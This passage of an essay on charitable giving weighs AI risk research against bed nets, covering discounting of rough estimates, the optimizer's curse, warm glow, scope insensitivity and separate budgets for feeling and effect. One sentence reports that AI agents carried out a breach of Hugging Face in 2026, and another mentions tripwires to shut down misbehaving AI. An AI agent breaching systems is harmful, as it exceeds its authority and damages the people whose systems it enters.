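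These figures are medians, but a donor who wants to do the most expected good needs the mean, which is higher because a small chance that the group is thousands of times better raises it. Guy Srinivasan, a commenter, noticed that Amodei's write-up confused the two, but very large estimates still shrank a great deal when he redid the calculations.

| Typical error in the estimate | Median | Mean |
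|---|---|---|
| A factor of 10 | 32 times a typical charity | 119 times |
| A factor of 100 | 4 times | 33 times |

The mean of the prior alone is 14 times the good a typical charity does, because a few charities do far more good than most. So even a very poor estimate of 1,000 times more than doubles what the donor should expect. As long as the error stays the same, a larger estimate always counts for more. Karnofsky's surprising result holds only if the donor's doubt grows with the claim. The median is 2 times a typical charity if a claim of 1,000 times could be wrong by a factor of 1,000, but only about 1.5 times if a claim of a million times could be wrong by a factor of a million.

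The same method applies to the choice between nets at $5,500 per life and AI risk research at $125. This illustration assumes that a typical charity saves a life for $550,000 and that the estimate for nets is usually right to within a factor of 1.6. After the adjustment, nets cost about $5,900 per expected life. The cost for AI risk research rises from $125 to about $2,200 if the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 10, and to about $12,300 if it is typically wrong by a factor of 100. AI risk research costs less than nets only if its estimate is typically wrong by less than a factor of about 27.

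A donor would struggle to tell which case she is in, because plausible guesses about what $1 billion would achieve already differ by a factor of 100.

The spread of the prior also matters. David Barry, another commenter, started with an official estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, could save a life for about $100. He assumed that only the best 5 percent of charities doing this work would achieve that. If the cost of saving a life varied by a factor of 10,000 across the middle 95 percent of these charities, the typical one would save a life for $4,500. If it varied by only a factor of ten, the typical one would save a life for $260. He thought the size of this spread was the real disagreement between GiveWell, which didn't recommend these charities, and Giving What We Can, which did.

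### What the commenters objected to

Carl Shulman, who wrote about existential risk, argued against the prior assumption that charities' effectiveness follows a bell curve. Under a bell curve, only about one charity in tens of thousands is more than four standard deviations better than average, and only about one in hundreds of billions is more than seven. Someone who really held this prior could never accept that vaccinating against smallpox, or breeding the crops of the Green Revolution, had done far more good than ordinary giving, because any evidence for it would look like a mistake or a hoax.

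Shulman also pointed out an absurd consequence of being certain that no charity does immense good. Astronomers have found most of the large asteroids that could hit Earth, at a cost of a few million dollars a year. If humanity has a good chance of a very long future, that money did immense good. A donor who is certain that no charity does so must therefore conclude, without investigating the question, that humanity has no good chance of such a future.

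Karnofsky conceded that a bell curve was unreasonable for the number of lives saved, and said he had used it for simplicity. He thought a bell curve on a logarithmic scale was defensible, and believed, without having proved it, that most distributions with fatter tails would lead to the same broad conclusions. He is partly right. One fatter-tailed prior assumes that, at any level of effectiveness, a quarter of the charities that reach it are at least twice that good. Under that prior, an estimate of 10 with an error of 1 shrinks to about 9.7 rather than 5, so a reasonably careful estimate barely changes. But if the error is as large as the estimate, bigger claims still count for less.

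Ord questioned whether the error should grow that fast, and suggested setting it to half the estimate or to the estimate's square root. With half, the donor's expectation peaks at 1 and then falls as before. With the square root, it becomes X/(1 + X), which keeps rising towards 1. Karnofsky answered that the error must grow in proportion to the estimate to keep the chance that a calculation is worthless constant, which he thought was realistic for very rough calculations. Someone who believes that bold claims usually come with more careful work would not accept that premise.

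Yudkowsky objected to the example in which an estimate of 10, with an error of 1, becomes 5. The prior makes anything near 10 almost impossible, and the estimate makes anything near 0 almost impossible. Averaging the two gives 5, which neither supports. He thought a person in that position should admit confusion and look for the mistake. This is good advice for a donor who finds AI risk research thousands of times better than anything else she has considered, because either her calculation or her idea of what charity can achieve is probably badly wrong.

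Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that an asteroid programme either does nothing or saves the world, whereas a bell curve makes it almost as likely to kill billions as to save them. Karnofsky replied that his curves described the error in an estimate of expected value, not the possible outcomes. In most such cases, the chance that a programme works is a guess and can be far too high.

Beckstead accepted that a donor should adjust her estimates, and that an extremely high one could even count against a charity. But he thought Karnofsky's prior suited health charities in poor countries, about which much is known, and not efforts to prevent extinction. He didn't think it would be shocking if people could slightly reduce the risk of extinction. Karnofsky wanted the prior to cover all opportunities to give. In his experience, many projects had looked enormously valuable in rough calculations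 and few had worked out. No formula can settle their disagreement, which was about which past cases a new AI safety group resembles.

Discounting can also go too far, because an estimate may already include some of the discount. Greaves and MacAskill, for instance, assumed a far lower risk than experts tended to give, so a donor who treats their result as a raw guess and shrinks it again counts the same doubt twice. GiveWell later met this problem in its own work. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, it prefers to be suitably sceptical when setting each input, because a further penalty on the final figure would usually take it below what the staff believe.

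Amodei thought his formula showed that rough estimates mislead, and he did not think donors should use it to produce exact figures. He compared calculating a charity's expected value to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth. He also doubted that he would ever face a real choice between a charity for existential risk and one for poverty, because most existential dangers were too distant and poorly understood to act on. Jonah S. replied that the best charities may be many orders of magnitude better than the rest, and that intuition often fails to register such differences. Both points apply to AI risk research. Multiplying guesses can easily produce an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand, but intuition does not distinguish well between one life and a thousand.

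### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Comparing many charities makes the problem worse. Imagine ten charities that each save exactly 0.2 lives per $1,000, or one life for $5,000. A donor's estimate for each is unbiased, with a typical error of 0.1 lives. She picks the charity with the highest estimate, which will be about 0.35 on average, so she expects to save a life for around $2,800. With a hundred such charities, she would expect to save one for around $2,200. Her estimates are too high in these cases because, although she isn't biased about any single charity, she picks the one she has overestimated most.

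The option with the highest estimated value is likely to be overestimated, an effect that the decision analysts Smith and Winkler described in 2006 as the optimizer's curse. It is strongest where estimates are roughest, so it applies directly to AI risk research. In Greaves and MacAskill's comparison of dangers, AI risk, the cause with the least data, ranked first. A donor should expect that result if AI risk research is the best option, but she would also often see it if the causes were equally good.

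Like Karnofsky, Smith and Winkler recommend starting with a prior, shrinking each estimate towards it according to the estimate's error, and choosing the highest result. Christian Smith, who worked on GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness models for about two and a half years, doubts that donors can do this. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he says the method works for an organisation that can see how wrong it usually is from a long record of its estimates and the measured results. Donors to new causes have no such record, so they have to invent the prior and the error as well as the estimate.

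Smith describes how he might guess the chance that someone will copy a human brain into a computer in his lifetime. He starts at 1 in 10,000, changes it to 1 in 100, then compromises on 1 in 1,000. Using such a number in a formula does not make it better founded.

Karnofsky admitted that he could not write down his prior. He thought his brain drew on far more experience than he could list, and that a formula would lose most of it. Smith agrees that intuition deserves respect, but objects to calling this a Bayesian adjustment. In Smith's view, if Karnofsky really had a prior, he could draw it and do the calculation. Otherwise, he is using good judgement, and the mathematical name makes it sound more rigorous than it is.

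Smith offers no formula of his own, but he suggests evaluating an opportunity with several models, asking experts who think in different ways, and preferring projects whose results will show whether the model was right. Karnofsky's practical advice is similar. Smith's criticism gives donors reason to doubt any particular discounted figure, such as the $12,300 above, but it doesn't justify going back to the original $125. A donor who chose an opportunity because it had the highest estimate still has good reason to think that estimate is too high, even if she can't say by how much.

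### From rejecting the Singularity Institute to funding the field

Karnofsky applied these doubts to AI in a 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Singularity Institute. Tallinn wanted research on tools such as hidden tripwires that would shut down a misbehaving AI, but granted that their value was hard to assess so far in advance. Karnofsky replied that this difficulty was "exactly my issue" (GiveWell, 2011).

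In May 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not recommend the Institute. He again rejected the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of success would be enough to justify donating, and noted that the Institute's leading figures rejected it too. Most of the post was about the Institute itself, whose plan he thought might increase the danger. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. For that reason, he put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if the Institute built a vastly superhuman AI with goals it had proved to be safe, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof.

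Karnofsky also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. A tool works out the best plan and displays it, as Google Maps does with a route, and the user decides whether to follow it, whereas an agent carries out the plan itself. He expected that very advanced AI could work as a tool too. Finally, he saw little sign that the Institute was competent, and concluded that withholding money would probably serve its mission better than donating. He still considered reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy.

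In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser, the Institute's new director, largely agreed that it had been incompetent in the past. When he phoned its advisers, most told him that nobody at the Institute had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky denied that calling a system a tool made it much easier to design safely. A systems administrator added that people naturally turn tools into agents, because once a program answers reliably, they let it act without their approval. The AI industry has since done this on a large scale, and agents carried out OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in 2026.

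Four years later, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy and called it an outstanding opportunity.

Much of the change was in the evidence. In 2012 Karnofsky suspected that experts ignored the Institute because of an unspoken distinction between tools and agents. As he recounts for Open Philanthropy, he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues mostly had no concrete reasons for dismissing the danger. Many had not thought about it, and some feared looking unserious. When Bostrom's book appeared, Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use the argument about tools against it, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right goals was a real problem. Progress in machine learning also made Karnofsky think that agents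 might be easier to build than tools, and that people might be unable to see how either reached its conclusions. The Institute had also become better run.

These separate checks agreed, which is the kind of evidence he had told donors to look for in 2011. His 2016 case rested on the importance of the problem, how few people worked on it and whether money could help, rather than on a large estimate. He had also realized that key people in the field usually argued for probabilities of at least 1 or 10 percent, not tiny ones.

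But his method also changed. He had believed that good ideas come from trying something, seeing the result and adjusting, and he distrusted projects where this was impossible. Then he studied the history of philanthropy, including 100 claimed successes, and found more impressive ones than he expected. Many had come from following the original plan without much feedback. In his model's terms, large successes were more common than his prior implied, as Shulman had argued using the examples of smallpox and the Green Revolution. He also stopped treating a lack of expert support as strong evidence against an idea, and decided to spend more time investigating ideas that sounded strange.

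Karnofsky considered whether his social life had played a part, since he now shared a house with Beckstead, and judged it a minor factor. He could hardly measure its influence, and because he relied on intuition, outsiders can't measure it either. This is a drawback of the approach he defended in 2011.

Karnofsky's change of view shows that a donor can be as wrong about the prior as about the estimate, though it does not refute the case for discounting rough estimates. He corrected his prior partly by talking to people who worked on AI rather than by calculating.

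## Keeping separate budgets for effect and for feeling

Even a carefully discounted estimate will never favour the choir in the donor's home town. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute proposed that donors like her give to such causes anyway, from a small separate budget guided by their feelings, and let calculation alone decide the rest.

### Fuzzies, status and utilons

In *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* (2009), Yudkowsky lists three things a donor can buy. "Fuzzies" are the good feelings that come from helping, which economists call warm glow. Status is the admiration of other people. "Utilons" are units of good done, and a donor who wants the most of them per dollar looks for the marginal donation with the highest expected value. Yudkowsky considers all three legitimate goals, but thinks a single gift meant to provide all of them will do each badly.

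Yudkowsky starts from an old puzzle about a lawyer who spends an hour volunteering at a soup kitchen, when the lawyer could work an extra hour and pay someone else to do the work for longer. He doesn't object if volunteering keeps the lawyer motivated, as long as the lawyer also donates some of their earnings. He treats his own small kindnesses the same way. On a walk, he once saw a parked car with its boot wide open and rang the doorbell to tell the owner. He already worked for a nonprofit, so he could hardly claim that this was the best use of his minute for other people. He called it a selfish good deed that restored his willpower and kept him from being an altruist only in theory. To his surprise, it still felt good when he thought of it that way, though he warned that other people might react differently.

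For fuzzies, he advises a new billionaire to give $10,000 anonymously to a hard-working woman who is about to drop out of college because her husband's work hours have been cut. For status, the billionaire should give $100,000 to the most fashionable X-Prize, a contest for technical feats, and brag about it for five years. For utilons, the billionaire should put all outcomes on a common scale, state the uncertainty as probabilities, and give to the charity with the most expected utilons per dollar until another charity offers more.

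In Yudkowsky's view, the billionaire should spend at least 20 times as much on utilons as on fuzzies, so anyone who makes the $10,000 gift should also give at least $200,000 to causes chosen by calculation. Yudkowsky regards the $10,000 as a 5 percent overhead on staying altruistic. He doesn't count the money for status as altruism, and compares it to buying a speedboat to impress friends.

An ordinary large gift, such as $10 million to a breast cancer charity, mixes the three aims. Yudkowsky thinks this is far better than spending the money on parties. But it is less moving than watching one person's life change, and it gives the donor less to talk about than funding an X-Prize would. He also expects that many neglected charities could do orders of magnitude more good with the money.

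### What the rule does to a gift of $1,000

A donor who splits $1,000 at 20 to 1 would spend about $952 on utilons and $48 on fuzzies. Suppose, as before, that AI risk research saves one life in expectation for $125 and mosquito nets save one for $5,500. She loves the choir, but giving to it saves nobody. Nets are a compromise because they save lives and she can picture the children who sleep under them.

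| How she gives the $1,000 | Expected lives saved | Warm glow |
|---|---|---|
| All to the choir | 0 | strong |
| All to nets, as a compromise | 0.18 | moderate |
| $48 to the choir, $952 to AI risk research | 7.6 | almost as strong as in the first row |
| All to AI risk research | 8 | weak |

The third row beats the compromise on both counts and saves only 0.4 fewer expected lives than the last. This works only if $48 for the choir pleases her nearly as much as $1,000 would. It also depends on the estimate of $125 per life. If she believes the discounted figure of $12,300 instead, the $952 should go to nets. Yudkowsky's essay never mentions AI, and a donor can accept everything in it and give nothing to AI risk research.

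Brian Tomasik, a utilitarian, thought that feelings do level off in this way. In *Yudkowsky on "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately"* (2009), he argued that giving 95 percent to risky causes with a high expected value and 5 percent to visible help is nearly as good as giving everything to the risky causes, and much easier to live with. He was tempted to do this himself. He found it hard to go through life knowing there was a more than 99.9 percent chance that all his efforts would make no difference, and he wanted to be sure that he had reduced at least a little suffering.

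Tomasik also suspected that much of donors' caution about speculative projects is a wish for fuzzies. A donor who says she gives to several charities to diversify her portfolio may mean she would feel awful if her only cause failed. If that is her reason, she could protect her feelings with a small gift to a soup kitchen, using much less than half her budget. Another forum user, Arepo, wondered who the advice was for, since committed utilitarians seldom worry about fuzzies and other people seldom think in these terms. Tomasik's own case suggests that some committed utilitarians do worry about fuzzies.

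Some donors don't need the smaller budget because AI is the subject they love, so a gift to an AI group already brings them fuzzies. Separate budgets can still help such a donor check her reasons. Once she has spent $48 on the project that fascinates her, she can ask whether she would send it the other $952 if the subject bored her. If she wouldn't, she was basing the decision on her fascination when she had meant to base it on the calculation.

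### Warm glow as a term in an equation

The proposal assumes that donors want something for themselves besides the good their money does. The economist James Andreoni built this assumption into a formal model. His 1990 paper, *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, lists social pressure, guilt, sympathy and a desire for warm glow among the possible motives for giving.

In the older theory, a donor cares about her own consumption, x, and about the total amount a charity receives from everyone, G. Her utility is U(x, G), and a dollar from a stranger pleases her as much as a dollar from herself. Andreoni added her own gift, g, as a third term:

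U(x, G, g).

Her gift now counts twice, once as part of G and once because it is hers.

If the government taxes her $10 and passes the money to the charity, then under the older theory she gives exactly $10 less, because that leaves both her consumption and the charity's total unchanged. Economists call this complete crowding out. Under Andreoni's theory she cuts her gift by less than $10, because paying a tax gives her no warm glow. Empirical studies had found that public spending displaced far less private giving than the older theory implied, and Andreoni designed his model to fit those findings.

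A numerical version shows the size of the effect. Let

U = 0.5 ln x + 0.4 ln G + 0.1 ln g,

and suppose she has $100 and nobody else gives. She gives $50. After the $10 tax, a donor with the same total weight on giving but no warm glow would give $40, while she gives $41.19. The tax has crowded out 88 percent of itself. Now suppose that other people already give $1,000. She gives only $17.62, and the tax lowers that by $1.86, so the crowding out is just 19 percent. Her money barely changes the total, and nearly all her reason to give is the glow. A donor with no warm glow would give nothing.

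AI risk research in 2026 resembles the second case, because a few large funders supply most of the money. Someone who wants the field to have money and doesn't care who provides it might well keep her $1,000. On this model, the small donors who remain give mostly for the satisfaction. But the model measures good by the field's total budget, so it leaves out donors who give because they have found a project the large funders missed.

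Laboratory tests of the model have produced very different results. In a 1998 experiment by Bolton and Katok, two players started with either $18 and $2 or $15 and $5, and the richer player could give money to the other. Shifting $3 to the poorer player at the start reduced gifts by 74 percent of that amount. In other experiments, this crowding out ranged from none to complete.

Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, pointed out that incomplete crowding out is weak evidence for a model designed to produce it. They tested another of the model's implications, that crowding out should shrink as other people give more. They paired each participant with a child whose home had suffered a serious fire. The participant could give money for the Red Cross to buy the child books, and the only other money for those books came from the experimenters. As the model implies,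 crowding out was lower when the experimenters gave a lot (82 percent) than when they gave little (97 percent).

Warm glow was nevertheless weak, with an average weight in the participants' estimated utility less than a twentieth that of altruism. About 9 percent of participants gave only for the warm glow, and the rest divided roughly equally between people who cared only about the child and people with both motives. The economists did not extend this finding to every kind of charity, and it is easy to care about a child who has just lost her home. AI risk research has no such recipient, so warm glow could matter much more there, or people could give less.

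### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Separate budgets make sense because strong feelings don't reliably go with large benefits. The best-known evidence for this comes from a survey about birds.

After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, Exxon hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to examine whether surveys can put a price on damage to nature. Such surveys could increase the compensation Exxon owed, though one of the economists later wrote that the company put no pressure on the team. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked shoppers in two malls what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating waterfowl die. Each of the three versions of the questionnaire gave a different number of birds that the covers would save.

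| Birds saved | Respondents | Median offer | Mean offer | Mean offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $25 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $25 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $25 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

People offered only a tenth more on average when the number of birds was a hundred times larger, and the difference was not statistically significant in most tests. This slow growth in feeling or willingness to pay is called scope insensitivity.

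The survey is weaker evidence about donors than its fame suggests. The shoppers didn't actually pay anything, and each saw only one number, so no one said that 2,000 birds matter as much as 200,000. In a companion survey about oil spills, answers also depended on how the question was asked. When asked yes or no whether they would pay $1,000, 34 percent of people agreed, but only 3 percent offered that much when they could name their own figure. The shoppers may have been expressing general goodwill towards birds, for which $25 was a comfortable amount.

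They may also have been thinking in proportions. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) explains that ten deaths in a village of 200 alarm people far more than ten deaths in a country of millions. Even 200,000 birds can seem few beside all the birds that migrate across a continent. If this explains the result, human extinction might be an exception, since it would kill everyone. But a donor who thinks in proportions would still miss the difference between the futures that Greaves and MacAskill consider, whose populations differ by a factor of ten billion.

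AI risk research comes out ahead of bed nets in the expected-value calculation because so many people are at stake. A donor who goes by the strength of her feelings fails to count most of those people, which is why Yudkowsky wants donors to allocate the larger budget without relying on feelings.

### One hungry girl, and what arithmetic does to sympathy

Getting donors to calculate might make them less generous. Small and colleagues looked for this effect in four experiments around a university in Pennsylvania. They paid people $5 to fill in a survey about technology, then gave them a letter asking them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and description of Rokia, a poor seven-year-old girl in Mali, while others gave statistics about hunger in Africa.

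In the first experiment, half of the 121 participants began by reading a short lesson on how people react more strongly to one person in trouble than to numbers. Those who didn't read it gave an average of $2.83 for Rokia and $1.17 in response to the statistics. The lesson made giving more consistent by lowering the average gift for Rokia to $1.36, while the average for the statistics stayed about the same, at $1.26.

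A second experiment, with 99 people, tested whether the lesson had sounded like a hint that people give too much to individuals. Some read that donors react "more" to individuals and others that they react "less" to statistics. The wording made no significant difference. A third experiment, with 159 people, dropped the lesson and put Rokia's story and the statistics in the same letter. People who read this letter gave $1.43 on average, compared with $2.38 for those who read only Rokia's story and $1.14 for those who read only the statistics.

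The fourth experiment, with 165 people, bears most directly on the choice between feeling and calculation. Before reading the letter, some participants solved short problems, such as how far an object travels in 360 seconds at five feet per minute. Others wrote down what they felt on hearing words such as "baby". Those who had described their feelings gave Rokia $2.34 on average, and those who had solved problems gave her $1.19. Both groups gave around $1.50 in response to the statistics.

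These results seem to count against Yudkowsky's proposal. A commenter called Nikita cited the experiments against it under a repost of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nikita thought asking ordinary donors to dissect their motives could put them off giving altogether, and preferred to attract them with celebrities and good feeling, then direct the money well. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky seemed to be writing for people who were already effective altruists.

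The experiments have not held up well, however. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat them, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, which failed. Whether the letter described a single victim explained essentially none of the variation in donations, and the confidence interval ruled out an effect larger than 0.3 percent of that variation.

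Related experiments have had similar results. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (2024), Majumder, Tai and colleagues repeated another classic study with 2,003 Americans online. They found no difference in willingness to contribute between one identified victim and one unidentified victim, according to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*. Feldman, who worked on that replication, also points to a reanalysis of the earlier literature, in which the average correlation between identifying a victim and giving was 0.002, practically zero, after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) likewise found that appeals about one victim raised no more than appeals about many.

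Stories may still affect feelings without affecting gifts. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) found that a child's picture and story stirred more emotion but did not make people willing to donate more. In one test, people were willing to donate less after reading a letter from the parents of a child who had died of cancer than after reading a plain account of a hospital's work. Unit asking, a simple arithmetic prompt, did raise the amounts. In this technique, the fundraiser first asks what the donor would give to help one child, and then what she would give to help the whole group.

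So Nikita's worry has lost much of its support. Small and colleagues found that calculation removes the extra sympathy people have for a single victim, but larger studies haven't found the extra giving this sympathy was supposed to produce. Those studies also weaken the common explanation that AI risk research struggles to attract ordinary donors because it has no individual victim like Rokia to feature in its fundraising letters.

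A field experiment by economists Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood suggests that donors differ in how they react to evidence. They tested fundraising letters for Freedom from Hunger, an American charity. Every letter told the story of a person the charity had helped, and some added a passage on scientific evidence that its programmes work. Over the whole mailing list, the evidence made no difference. Among recent donors, it made those who had given large gifts more likely to give, while those who had given small ones gave less.

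Karlan and Wood use Andreoni's distinction to explain the difference. On their account, large donors care about results, so evidence encourages them, while small donors want the warm glow of giving, which a paragraph of research findings spoils. This is plausible, but subgroup effects that cancel out over the whole sample can easily arise by chance. Income and education might also account for part of the difference between the two groups.

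None of these experiments asked anyone to give to AI risk research, or to any other work on global catastrophes. People who give to AI risk research may differ from typical recipients of fundraising mail. Rain, for example, supported the Singularity Institute in 2010 while expecting it to fail.

### Binding the two together

Some effective altruists accept separate budgets as advice for individuals but want charities to combine effect and feeling by making effective giving more moving. They compare the Against Malaria Foundation's website, which is plain and full of numbers, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation's, which opens with a sick child. For dangers in the far future, which have no living victims to interview, they suggest fiction and vivid descriptions of what people stand to lose. They also see a risk that charities will spend too much on marketing and attract supporters who care less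 about results. Part of their case rests on the claim that people give more to help identified victims, which the replications have since undermined.

The psychologists Lucius Caviola and Joshua Greene combine effect and feeling differently, by letting the donor divide her gift. In *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching* (2023), they first asked participants to name their favourite charity. They then described Deworm the World, which treats children for parasitic worms, as one of the most effective charities in the world. When participants had to choose between the two, only 18 percent chose Deworm the World, according to Harvard Gazette's *Nudging donors toward more effective giving* (2023). When they could also split the money equally, a majority did, and the effective charity received 76 percent more.

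Suppose 100 donors each give $100. Without the option to split, the effective charity gets $1,800. With it, the charity gets about $3,170, and the favourites still get more than two-thirds of the money. At least 51 donors split, which accounts for $2,550 or more of the $3,170. So no more than six can have given the effective charity their whole $100, down from 18. The option greatly improved what most people did, but at least two-thirds of those who would have given everything to the effective charity seem to have split their money instead.

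Whether bundling is an improvement therefore depends on what the donor would have done otherwise. Splitting $1,000 equally between the choir and AI risk research, at $125 per life, saves four lives in expectation, compared with none if the donor would have given it all to the choir and 7.6 if the donor would have followed Yudkowsky's rule.

In a second study, participants liked the bundle more when the other charity in it was described as effective than when it was described neutrally or as popular. Apparently they wanted effectiveness as well as attachment, not just variety. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (2014), an earlier study by Caviola and colleagues, found that people who saw one charity at a time gave more to the one with low overheads, but people who saw two side by side gave more to the one that achieved more per dollar. Many donors care about effectiveness when they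 can judge it, which is much harder for an AI safety group than for a bed net charity.

Caviola and Greene chose to work on where people give rather than how much, because a donor can rarely give ten times as much, while the best charities may do far more than ten times as much good as typical ones. They later founded Giving Multiplier, a website that adds money to a donor's gift if she splits it between an effective charity and another one. In their experiments, a match that grew with the effective charity's share increased donations to that charity by a further 55 percent. The site raised over $1.5 million in its first 14 months. According to EA Forum's *Giving Multiplier*, by October 2024 it was adding between 9 and 90 percent to gifts that sent at least a tenth to a charity on its list.

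About a third of donors were willing to pay for other people's matches, according to the Harvard Gazette. They should count as a benefit of the match only money that would not have reached an effective charity anyway. Suppose one of them funds a match with $20 that she would otherwise have given to Deworm the World, and half of it goes to the recipient's favourite animal shelter. Deworm the World gains only if the match leads the recipient to give it more than $10 extra.

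*Giving Multiplier after 14 months* explains that the site doesn't try to argue people out of their favourite charities because, in many studies, short arguments for effective giving had little or no effect on most people. Yudkowsky has made a similar concession elsewhere, arguing that people keep their money in separate mental accounts, so hearing about another cause may increase the total they give, while quarrels over which cause is best may reduce it.

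Yudkowsky's separate budgets and Caviola and Greene's bundle both let a donor give part of her money out of attachment and part for results. Yudkowsky wants the donor to plan the split herself and keep the part for feeling below 5 percent. Caviola and Greene offer donors who would otherwise give everything to their favourite charity an easy, preset option of giving it half.

### Calling a preference a bias

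People split their gifts even without a website to encourage it. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, repeated a set of experiments by Baron and Szymanska with 1,403 Americans. Participants divided money between two charities and on average gave some to the less efficient one, although by Landsburg's argument for giving everything to the best charity, they should have given it nothing. The effect size for giving to the less efficient charity was 0.63 standard deviations when each charity ran a single project, and 1.18 when the less efficient one ran several.

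The size of this effect is hard to interpret. Nobody could give less than nothing to the worse charity, so careless answers alone would push the average above zero. One result from Baron and Szymanska's original study is more revealing, though each experiment had only about 80 people. The researchers asked participants which division was the most efficient and which was right. The division people called right gave more to the less efficient charity than the one they called most efficient, so at least some of them understood the efficiency argument and rejected it.

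Chan and Feldman call such choices biases because, following Baron and Szymanska, they measure gifts by the total good each dollar does. Anyone who accepts that standard can use the results to avoid mistakes, but the experiment didn't test the standard itself. A participant who thinks fairness requires giving something to both groups hasn't miscalculated, and a larger sample would not show that he is wrong about fairness.

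Small and colleagues write that there is no correct answer to how much a person should give, so their experiments cannot show that people gave too much to Rokia or too little to the millions of others in need. They could call only the inconsistency between the two a bias. A donor can remove it by giving less to Rokia, as their participants did, or by giving more to everyone else, and the experiments don't show which is better.

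Experiments can still undermine a justification that rests on a factual claim. If a donor defends her gift by saying her sympathy is strongest where the need is greatest, the bird survey is evidence against that claim, though not very strong. If she says she needs a little visible success to keep giving, a researcher could follow donors for some years and find out whether those with a budget for fuzzies keep giving longer. Yudkowsky's 5 percent depends on a claim of this kind, which he supports only with his own experience. The right figure might be 1 percent for one person and 20 percent for another.

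No experiment of this sort is relevant to a donor who simply says that the choir is hers to support. Under Aaron's repost, the commenter who had answered Nikita objected to treating gifts to churches, soup kitchens and school fundraisers as a way to keep people motivated to fund the important causes. The people who give to them usually think that these are important causes. A woman who sends $48 to the choir where she learned to sing may not see the gift as a way to sustain her altruism, and if she is right, the calculation doesn't explain why she should give no more than $48.

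## Giving out of attachment, fear or sympathy

In 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had spent years helping Open Philanthropy decide where to give, donated to a campaign that she didn't think was the best use of her money. The US Senate was considering the Save Our Bacon Act, which would have undone state laws such as California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in extreme confinement. Cotra and her husband gave to a producers' association that opposed the act, and she cried when they made the decision. In *Giving from the heart* she explains that she expects superintelligent AI within years and thinks that getting through its arrival without disaster is by far the most important priority. But she hated factory farming and the idea of refusing to join the animals' fight because the money might later pay for AI safety experiments.

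Michael Dickens, the donor who modelled the cost of solving alignment, had the opposite regret. He had been concerned about existential risk for more than ten years without giving directly to a charity that worked on it. Late in 2024 he explained that such charities put him off. Animal suffering was so vast that it felt irresponsible to him to put anything else first, and people who talked about human extinction often seemed to forget that other creatures can suffer. For a while he funded animal groups with the far future in mind, and then academics who study which causes matter most, partly so that he wouldn't have to think about it himself. He came to believe that distaste had kept him from acting on a conclusion he already accepted. His estimate of the chance of catastrophe hadn't really risen, but the threat had started to feel visceral, and he thought AI was the most likely cause of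 his own death.

Feelings drew Cotra away from AI risk research, and they kept Dickens away for a decade before drawing him in. So a donor who justifies giving to an AI group by saying that the subject frightens her has to accept the same kind of justification from someone who gives to help pigs or support a choir. Dickens called his feeling a mistake, while Cotra didn't fully endorse hers but saw something in it that she wanted to honour.

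### What a donor may keep for her own life

Several philosophers have given reasons to side with Cotra. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist with young children and no job. A colleague can get him a post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the post will go to someone who would pursue the work more zealously. Judged by consequences alone, George should obviously take it. Williams objects that this treats George's opposition as one more feeling to weigh, when it is one of the commitments he has built his life around. He argues that someone who must drop such commitments whenever doing so would have better consequences is cut off from his own actions and loses his integrity.

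Cotra's reluctance to sit out the fight for animals is partly of this kind, since she opposed factory farming long before the bill came up for debate. But Williams's argument applies to projects that are central to a person's life, and few donations are that important. A man who gives because he saw a sad video this morning can't appeal to it. People who have organised their lives around AI safety can, even if they come to think that mosquito nets do more good. The argument concerns what morality can demand of them, though, and gives no reason to think that their money achieves more.

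Susan Wolf asked in *Moral Saints* (1982) whether anyone should want to be as good as possible. Her moral saint is a person whose every action is as morally good as it can be. The saint has little time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve a backhand, because those hours could go to helping someone, and Wolf finds such a life strangely barren. She concludes that moral perfection is only one of the ideals by which people may reasonably judge a life. On this view a donor can support the choir without relying on Yudkowsky's justification that the $48 sustains her altruism. She pays for it as she might pay for oboe lessons. This is a good defence of the spending, but in making it she concedes that the gift is part of her own life and not an especially good way to help other people. A donor who sends money to AI researchers because their puzzles fascinate her could offer the same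 defence, with the same concession.

Samuel Scheffler turned the idea of a protected private life into a rule. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) he proposed what is now often called a personal prerogative, which lets each person give her own interests up to M times the weight that an impartial view gives them. She may choose an act that does less good than another as long as

good lost ≤ M × what the better act would cost her.

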